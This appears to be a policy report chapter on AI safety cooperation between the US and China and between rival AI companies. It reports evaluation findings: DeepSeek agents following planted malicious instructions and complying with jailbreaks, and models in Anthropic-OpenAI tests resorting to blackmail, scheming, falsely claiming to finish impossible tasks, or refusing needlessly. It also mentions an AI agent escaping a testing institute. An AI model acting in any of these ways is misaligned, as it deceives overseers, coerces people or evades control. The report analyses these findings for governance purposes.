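In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They have not announced any plan to test a model together. American officials already test Chinese models without asking permission, because many of the best ones are open-weight. Chinese officials can't do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models, and neither company offers its services in China.

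### China at the AI summits

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries. The declaration called many of AI's risks "inherently international in nature" and recommended international cooperation. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Britain brought together a smaller group of governments and leading developers, without China, who agreed to work on testing new models before release. Six months later, mostly the same governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, again without China.

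The Seoul statement does not explain China's absence. China also did not sign the broader ministerial statement that 27 other countries and the EU supported at the same summit. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, did sign the voluntary safety commitments that companies made there.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China joined about sixty countries in a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. Signatures on such declarations are therefore a poor predictor of which countries will test models together.

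China would prefer an organisation that any country can join. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, President Xi Jinping used the 2025 meeting of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. China would be a founder of the proposed organisation, whereas it would have to apply to join the existing Network, whose members are mostly American allies.

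### Who would be the Chinese partner?

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside the summit. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and had no clear testing role of its own. Some members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published assessments of dangerous capabilities.

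The British government can sign an agreement on behalf of UK AISI, which has its own testers, computers and security staff. In China, different organisations do these jobs:

- The science ministry sent a vice-minister to Bletchley.
- The Cyberspace Administration requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, with a strong emphasis on political content.
- The industry ministry oversees the think tank in the association, which has also organised voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies.
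- Laboratories and universities have much of the expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities.

A foreign government could therefore sign an agreement with the association without committing the regulator to anything. If the government dealt with the regulator instead, it might get a partner with legal power over companies but little interest in the same tests. It would also have to find out which organisations in the network might learn a secret it shared with one of them. It would need the three kinds of trust described earlier, in a partner's competence, intentions and ability to keep secrets, in several organisations at once.

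Responsibility on the American side is also split between departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that he manages the relationship with China on AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. CAISI, which has the testers, was set up in the Commerce Department. An incident channel needs officials who can reach their leaders at any hour, while an exchange of testing methods needs people who run tests. The two countries could reasonably choose different partners for the channel and the exchange, but they would have to name them.

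### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to study. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so CAISI could run the tests without the company's cooperation.

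The main findings were:

- **Capability:** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** One of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 at a cost 35% lower on average.
- **Hijacking:** Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
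- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Politics:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the report a political attack on open science. He said CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft, and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a threat from China.

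His objection is fair about hidden code, but that is a different danger from weak safeguards, so it doesn't refute the jailbreak result. A company that builds an agent on R1-0528 has reason to care whether a stranger can take it over, whatever DeepSeek intended.

A second difficulty is deciding whether to compare models alone or with their developers' safeguards. In a paper published in *Nature* about two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 by itself as moderate, roughly comparable with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It claimed a much better result when R1 ran with the company's external risk controls. Someone who downloads the weights does not get those controls, so tests of the weights alone are right for that user, but they may understate the protection in DeepSeek's own app.

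The political test poses a different problem for cooperation because Chinese and American engineers could hardly agree on a list of misleading party narratives, though they could agree on whether an agent had sent a password to an attacker. Including such a list in a safety report also gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report. CAISI could report this bias separately, since American users may still want to know about it.

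CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in 2026 it assessed the later Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. The joint assessment shows that allies can cooperate on testing a rival's model without the rival's help. But such tests begin only after the developer has released the weights, when nobody can recall them. Testers also learn nothing from them about models that a Chinese company is still developing or has decided to keep private.

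DeepSeek had less opportunity to correct testing mistakes than Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024, when the American and British institutes gave them early findings before release. If a tester sets up a model badly, its developer may be the first to notice. Unilateral testing lacks that check, though open weights at least let the developer repeat the tests.

### Which research can rivals share?

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors. The two governments have cooperated much less.

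Their 2025 paper identifies four risks for a state that works with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival more than the state itself and so narrow the state's lead.
- It could expose other national secrets. A study of how AI might attack a power grid, for example, could require details of the grid.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, perhaps by misusing shared computers.

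They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Raises capabilities generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
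| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms a claim that one side has already made. For example, an inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on the data it named. An evaluator trying to find out what data the developer used could learn much more. Similarly, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used does not show how to train a better model.

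Verification still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre may see its security systems. A state that helps design the checking equipment could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would help with software, but inspecting every chip in a device would be harder.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They get the lowest rating for every risk because they record knowledge both sides already have. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, who should report it and what the report should contain. They could also compare how companies decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

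Protocols can still be politically contentious because governments and companies have used international standards to help their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese use of telecommunications standards as an example, although they consider such misuse by China an exception.

Evaluations are riskier to cooperate on mainly because tests for biological, chemical or hacking capabilities can contain specialist secrets. The risk depends heavily on the subject. Two governments could work on tests for false or biased answers without discussing weapons. They could also build software for running evaluations without sharing the most sensitive test questions.

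The researchers rated risk using their own judgement and did not set out to measure benefits. Protocols may look safe partly because some of them accomplish little. The rating for evaluations may also be too optimistic for the newest models, because it predates Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws. A rival allowed to query a model like that could use the test itself to find such flaws.

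The paper also distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. The joint American and British tests were collaboration. Exchanging best practices with China would be coordination at most, so deciding to attempt it is politically easier.

### From the Beijing summit to the September texts

American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. The two governments held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

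Under Trump, the subject came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said in a television interview that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he planned to put "US best practices, US values" into the work and then spread them worldwide. He doubted the two sides would be talking at all if China were ahead in AI.

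Bessent repeated the last point in New York in June, when he said the greatest risk of AI was China taking the lead. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese news article whose headline accuses him of ranting, also reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in May that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on AI development and governance. By then, the two governments had agreed to open an official dialogue.

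Bessent made a more specific proposal, for an alert system, at talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Either country could use the system to flag AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

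Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published accounts of the results. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two governments will discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The next exchange was due by November. The fact sheet also promises a channel for SI incidents but doesn't define an incident.

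The Chinese statement largely matches the American one. It provides for a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" two months later. Neither term has an agreed technical meaning, so the difference matters less than the lack of a definition of an incident.

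Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger a notification and what each side would tell the other. A week after the summit, the headline of Brown (2026) was still *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, which suggests that the leaders approved the idea before officials had designed the system.

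American officials also set limits publicly. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, wrote on X that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

### Testing practices and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent came closest to promising an exchange about safety tests. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries would discuss shared risks. He also expected them to swap "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" that developers had not yet released. He described the alert channel as agreed, but not this exchange. His prepared remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

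His phrase could cover quite different things. A checklist for recording how testers set up a model would be a protocol, rated minimal risk above. A way of getting a model to perform better at hacking would fall under evaluations, and neither side would be likely to share it. Bessent did not mention joint tests or offer access to any model.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an APEC summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that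 the Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI, but it found no major breakthrough.

Bessent was more specific on television, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both governments put that in writing, it would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's reported version includes the general principle of human control but not the military commitment.

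Trump also said at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The White House published a fact sheet about the trip the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

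| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Written, September | Written, September |
| Incident channel | Written, September | Written, September |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | No matching commitment reported |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent on television, 19 November | General principle of human control, in Xinhua's account |
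| "Joint guardrails" | Trump at a press conference, 20 November | General call for coordination on safety, in Xinhua's account |

The two countries have more in writing than they had a year earlier. But the items most relevant to shared safety testing are based on American speeches, so a later official could drop them without breaking any published agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

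### The case for exchanges between rivals

An early warning about an AI accident could be far more valuable to the United States if it came from China than if it came from Britain. Britain and the United States are allies with many ways to learn about each other's accidents. They exchange intelligence, and their testers already know one another. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged an American hospital's computers, officials in Washington would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a mistake about China's intentions could start a military crisis. An early warning from Beijing could help them avoid that mistake.

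Such an escape can happen even at a well-resourced institute, as one did at UK AISI in July 2026. The American government had good reasons to regard that escape as an accident, but it would have had much less reason to believe a Chinese institute that explained itself only after the damage was done.

Better testing in China would also protect people elsewhere. Criminals anywhere can download an open-weight Chinese model, so Americans benefit if its developer discovers a dangerous capability before release. Improving the safeguards would help less, because anyone can remove them after downloading the weights. The developer's decision to publish the weights matters most, and a good pre-release test could change that decision.

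This requires little confidence in China's good faith. By the earlier formula, sharing is worthwhile when l/b, the ratio of possible loss to benefit, is below p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of good faith. If p is only 30%, the limit is 0.3/0.7, so a method is still worth sharing if its possible loss is less than about 43% of its benefit. A definition of an incident, or a list of what a test report should contain, could easily meet that condition.

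The argument that talking will itself build trust is weaker. Kydd's theory implies that gestures requiring little sacrifice reveal little, because a state planning to exploit the other side would make them too. Exchanging public checklists requires almost no sacrifice, so it would be weak evidence of honesty. Promptly reporting an embarrassing incident would be much stronger evidence, and the new channel could make such reports possible.

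### Leaked capability and false assurance

American officials already suspect that China benefits from American AI without permission. Bessent told Congress that Chinese developers "distill" American models, which means training their own models on the answers, and he called "distill" a polite word for stealing. If he is right, giving a Chinese tester extended access to an American model could give Chinese developers more answers to train on.

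Even an honest partner may gain something that the leader would rather keep. The simple formula misses this, because it counts a loss only when the partner breaks faith. Let r be what the leader loses as its rival becomes more capable through legitimate use of what it received. Sharing then pays only if

p × b − (1 − p) × l − r > 0.

If p = 0.5, b = 2 and l = 1, sharing is worth 0.5 before counting r. An r of 0.6 turns that into a loss of 0.1, even though the partner is no less honest. r is close to zero for a shared definition of an incident, but for a technique that brings out a model's best performance, it could be larger than everything else in the calculation. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes a Chinese professor, Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage, which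 in these terms means sharing only where r is small.

False assurance is a different problem, because it can arise even if no secret leaks. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a competent test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If an honest government reports that the model passed, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

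If the government hides half of the dangers it finds, only 40% of dangerous models lead to a warning. A favourable report then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. Anyone who assumed the report was complete would underestimate the danger by more than half. Chinese officials face the same problem, since they have no obvious way to tell whether an American report about a closed model is complete.

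An exchange of methods doesn't solve this, because a government can describe an excellent procedure and then not follow it. The exchange could even make matters worse if politicians presented it as proof that the models were safe. A government can also use dialogue to delay. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's aim at the summits was to keep talking and drag things out. He was discussing relations in general, but the warning applies to an AI dialogue without agreed tasks or dates.

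These objections are strong reasons not to give a rival access to an unreleased model or accept its verdict on one. They apply much less to the incident channel, which mostly needs a definition of an incident, a contact on each side and regular practice. The two governments could start by writing down whether an accidental escape counts, how soon they must report it and which details they may withhold.

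They could also try out their testing methods on a model that both can download, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their instruments in 1988. Each team would run the same public hacking tasks on Kimi K3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss and publish its settings and logs. Comparing the scores would show how much the two teams' results normally differ, which both sides need to know to tell a suspicious result from an ordinary disagreement. The scores would reveal little else that either side could not find out alone.

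## Companies as testing partners, and why norms made for states fit them badly

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, ran their own safety tests on each other's AI models. A year later they were working with Google DeepMind on a plan for shared testing standards. Companies, like governments, have to decide whom to trust, but many of the norms governments rely on, including treaties and sovereign equality, have no close equivalent for firms.

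### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already on sale. Each company queried the other's models through the public API, the interface that paying developers use, and neither shared its model weights. Each also relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

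The two companies did not have quite equal access. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may reveal that a model intends to deceive. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading this reasoning. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it (OpenAI, 2025).

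In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals acted as an automated auditor. It played the user, invented unusual situations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The main scores came from roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model rated them, normally without being told which model was being tested. OpenAI's most elaborate test, designed with the research group Apollo Research, put agents in 13 simulated jobs and ran each job 100 times. In one job, the agent received an impossible programming task, and the testers checked whether it claimed to have finished.

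| Subject | Tester | Main finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more readily than o3 or the Claude models | The companies' products may have extra safeguards |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |
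| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly | A harder version separated the models slightly |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini | The automatic grader made mistakes |
| Facts, without web search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions | All the models do very well with search |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best | OpenAI had designed most scenarios against its own small models |

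How the models compare on factual questions depends on how one values a refusal. On one set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 tried to answer nearly everything. If that ratio were one to one, a model that refused 70 of 100 questions would give 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that never refused would give 50 of each. Whether the model that refuses more often is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

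The scheming rates are averages across jobs, so they can hide large differences between jobs. A model that schemed in 91% of runs of one job and never in the other twelve would average 7%, the same as a model that schemed in 7% of runs of every job. OpenAI therefore also counted the jobs in which each model stayed below certain rates.

Rival companies also test each other's products clumsily. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and the software made OpenAI's models write tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's built-in method. This almost certainly caused the clear errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues did not think the problem changed their findings on misuse, but it made the more complicated tests hard to interpret. The American and British institutes had similar trouble with o1 in 2024.

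The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic needed little trust because the models were already public. Each company was also about to publish results on the other, so a careless tester could expect the same treatment in return. They compared findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. But neither was a neutral judge. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Opus 4.1, and each company wrote that its newer model had improved on some of the weaknesses.

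On 29 July, after the tests but before the companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It told Wired that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. It said OpenAI could still have access for safety tests. Testing could therefore stay separate from the commercial dispute, but only because Anthropic chose to allow it.

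Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would often work better. That would avoid having to choose a partner, but only for tests that are safe to publish.

### A standards body designed by rivals

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body under federal oversight. OpenAI traces its talks with Anthropic and Google to this proposal. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together on safety for several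 weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Nobody announced that the companies would test one another's models again. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report from that time, noted that the companies had published no joint text and had not said whether they would exchange test results. Most of what is known concerns the standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies now planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

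In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the planned authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

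Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the state. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to it, it can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI body without government backing could not force a developer to join, or fine it or bar it from the business if it refused. Membership might still become valuable if insurers or large customers required it. Lehane wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.

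Smaller developers have another objection. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those companies write them. Costs alone could favour large firms. If a required round of tests cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the tests, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the body's funding, which could also give the largest contributors the most influence.

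### Whom do companies admit?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. To become a member, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to take part in joint work. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

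The published criteria for admission are capability and conduct. A company can prove that it has a frontier model, but existing members, who compete with the applicant, decide what counts as a strong commitment to safety. All six members in 2025 were American. That may only reflect where most frontier developers are, since the criteria don't mention nationality. The French company Mistral and several Chinese developers also had strong models, but nothing public shows whether any of them applied.

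The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had a much wider membership. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The signatories promised to define which risks would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

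A company could join by making the promises, so membership didn't depend on shared political values. It didn't depend on past conduct either, because nobody checked whether a signatory kept its word before or after it joined. Companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Naver and G42 but not Mistral or the three Chinese signatories.

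Signing the commitments did not make a company acceptable to governments. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise the Chinese military. G42 became more acceptable to American partners because it agreed to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, and because the American and Emirati governments helped shape the security terms of that deal.

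Anthropic adopted a stricter rule in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China and other unsupported regions, and it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. A testing firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company would therefore lose even ordinary access to Claude.

Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the Singapore firm. Multiplying the shares gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, just under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the general ban on foreign control should still apply. American sanctions law also tests for majority ownership at each step in the chain.

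Anthropic mainly argued that governments in places such as China can legally force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. This is a reason to doubt that a partner can keep secrets, whatever its intentions. The same concern applies to other countries too, since American law can compel American companies to hand over foreigners' communications.

Political values only partly explain Anthropic's rule. The company called China authoritarian, but it sells its products in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies without democratic national governments. It also has a commercial reason to keep Chinese rivals from training their own models on Claude's answers. But profit does not fully explain the rule either, because an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

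The rule applies regardless of how an individual company behaves, so a Chinese-owned firm with excellent security and an honest record cannot earn an exception by passing an inspection. This makes the rule easy to apply and hard to evade with promises, but it excludes some testers who would have kept their word.

### A company's signature and a state's duty

Companies cannot make treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the rules, defines a treaty as an agreement between states. The International Court of Justice applied the distinction in 1952, after Iran nationalised its oil industry. Britain argued that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's agreement with Iran was also an agreement between the two governments. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute.

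Two developers can sign a contract, which may bind them more tightly than the April 2024 memorandum bound Britain and the United States. If one company leaked the other's model, a court could order it to pay damages. But a contract mainly protects the parties to it. If criminals used a leaked model to attack a hospital in another country, the hospital might have no claim under the contract.

A home government can also override a company's promise, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but many contracts excuse a company when the law forbids it to keep its promise. A foreign institute that relies on an American developer's promise therefore also depends on the US government, which may not have promised anything.

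The opposite problem arises when a company does harm, because states are not automatically responsible for what their companies do. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's if, for example, the company exercises governmental authority or acts under the state's direction. State ownership alone isn't enough. Zhipu's signature in Seoul therefore did not commit the Chinese government to anything. The Technology Innovation Institute is a harder case, because it belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council.

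*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states themselves to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. The paper bases this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. On this view, a state could break the law by leaving a dangerous developer unregulated, even if the developer's acts could not be attributed to the state. The argument is controversial because lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds states generally and what it requires.

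Governments also keep the final say when companies join international talks. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still set the agenda, conduct the negotiations and control how commitments take effect. A developer may therefore have no vote on an agreement about testing its own model, even if it holds the only copy.

Sovereign equality doesn't apply to companies, because there is no agreed reason why Google and a start-up with twenty employees should have an equal vote on testing standards. Suppose three large developers and ten small ones form a standards body. If each company has one vote, the small firms have ten votes out of thirteen and can impose tests that only the large firms have to pay for. If votes are proportional to spending on computing, and each large firm spends thirty times as much as a small one, the large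 firms have 90% of the votes. Neither method is obviously fair, and both leave out the public.

### What competition law allows

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that coordination between the main developers could count as restricting output. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition between members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the US Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

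The risk depends on what the companies agree:

- Telling one another about a jailbreak is probably safe. In 2014 American competition authorities wrote that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem.
- Agreeing how to run a test is also fairly safe if any company can use the method and each decides what to do with the result.
- Agreeing not to release a model until it passes a common test is riskier, because the companies would be limiting what customers can buy.
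- Agreeing to slow down development together is riskiest, since it comes closest to an ordinary agreement to restrict output.

The law also guards against dishonest cooperation. In the 1980s American steel companies learned that a widely used electrical safety code might be changed to allow plastic pipes for wiring. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued and won. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million after German carmakers used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak safety test and then have no reason to exceed it.

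Those involved disagree about whether companies need a legal exemption to cooperate on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government to consider one, while Lehane thought the companies could cooperate without it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that large companies could use an exemption to keep out smaller rivals.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take data. This seems sensible because it covers warnings that protect people outside the companies. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill would help developers exchange findings but would not clearly let them agree to delay a release.

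### When owners and policies change

A company's promises may not last, even if its present managers are sincere. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff, and it then largely stopped competing to build frontier models. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit, completed a major restructuring in October 2025.

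Governments change too, and new ones in London and Washington renamed both countries' AI safety institutes and changed their instructions. But a treaty binds the next government unless that government withdraws, whereas a company can quickly rewrite a voluntary policy. A written contract lowers this risk, especially if it lets a partner end access and demand that its data be deleted when the company changes owners.

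### Holding companies to account without a treaty

Companies cannot make treaties, but some international norms still apply to them. Other industries have faced the same problem, particularly private security, where companies supply armed guards in countries at war.

| | What it calls for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document, 2008 | Governments should choose, license and supervise private military and security companies carefully | The governments that hire or host them |
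| International code of conduct for private security companies, 2010 | Companies should limit the use of force, vet and train staff, report incidents and handle complaints | Since 2013, an association of companies, governments and civil society groups |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 2011 | Companies should look for ways they may harm people's rights, prevent the harm and help repair it | Mostly the companies, or courts where national law requires it |
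| White House accord, 2026 | AI developers should set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board |

None of these is legally binding on companies by itself. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted the Guiding Principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They address some of the difficulties above. They apply to companies of every size, but what a company should do depends on its size and on how severe the harm could be. When local law conflicts with human rights, a company should obey the law but is still responsible for finding ways to respect those rights as far as it can. A developer applying the principles to testing would consider whom a leaked model might harm before choosing a partner.

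A UN working group promotes the principles but cannot punish companies that break them, so some governments have turned parts of them into law. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, and courts can order them to comply.

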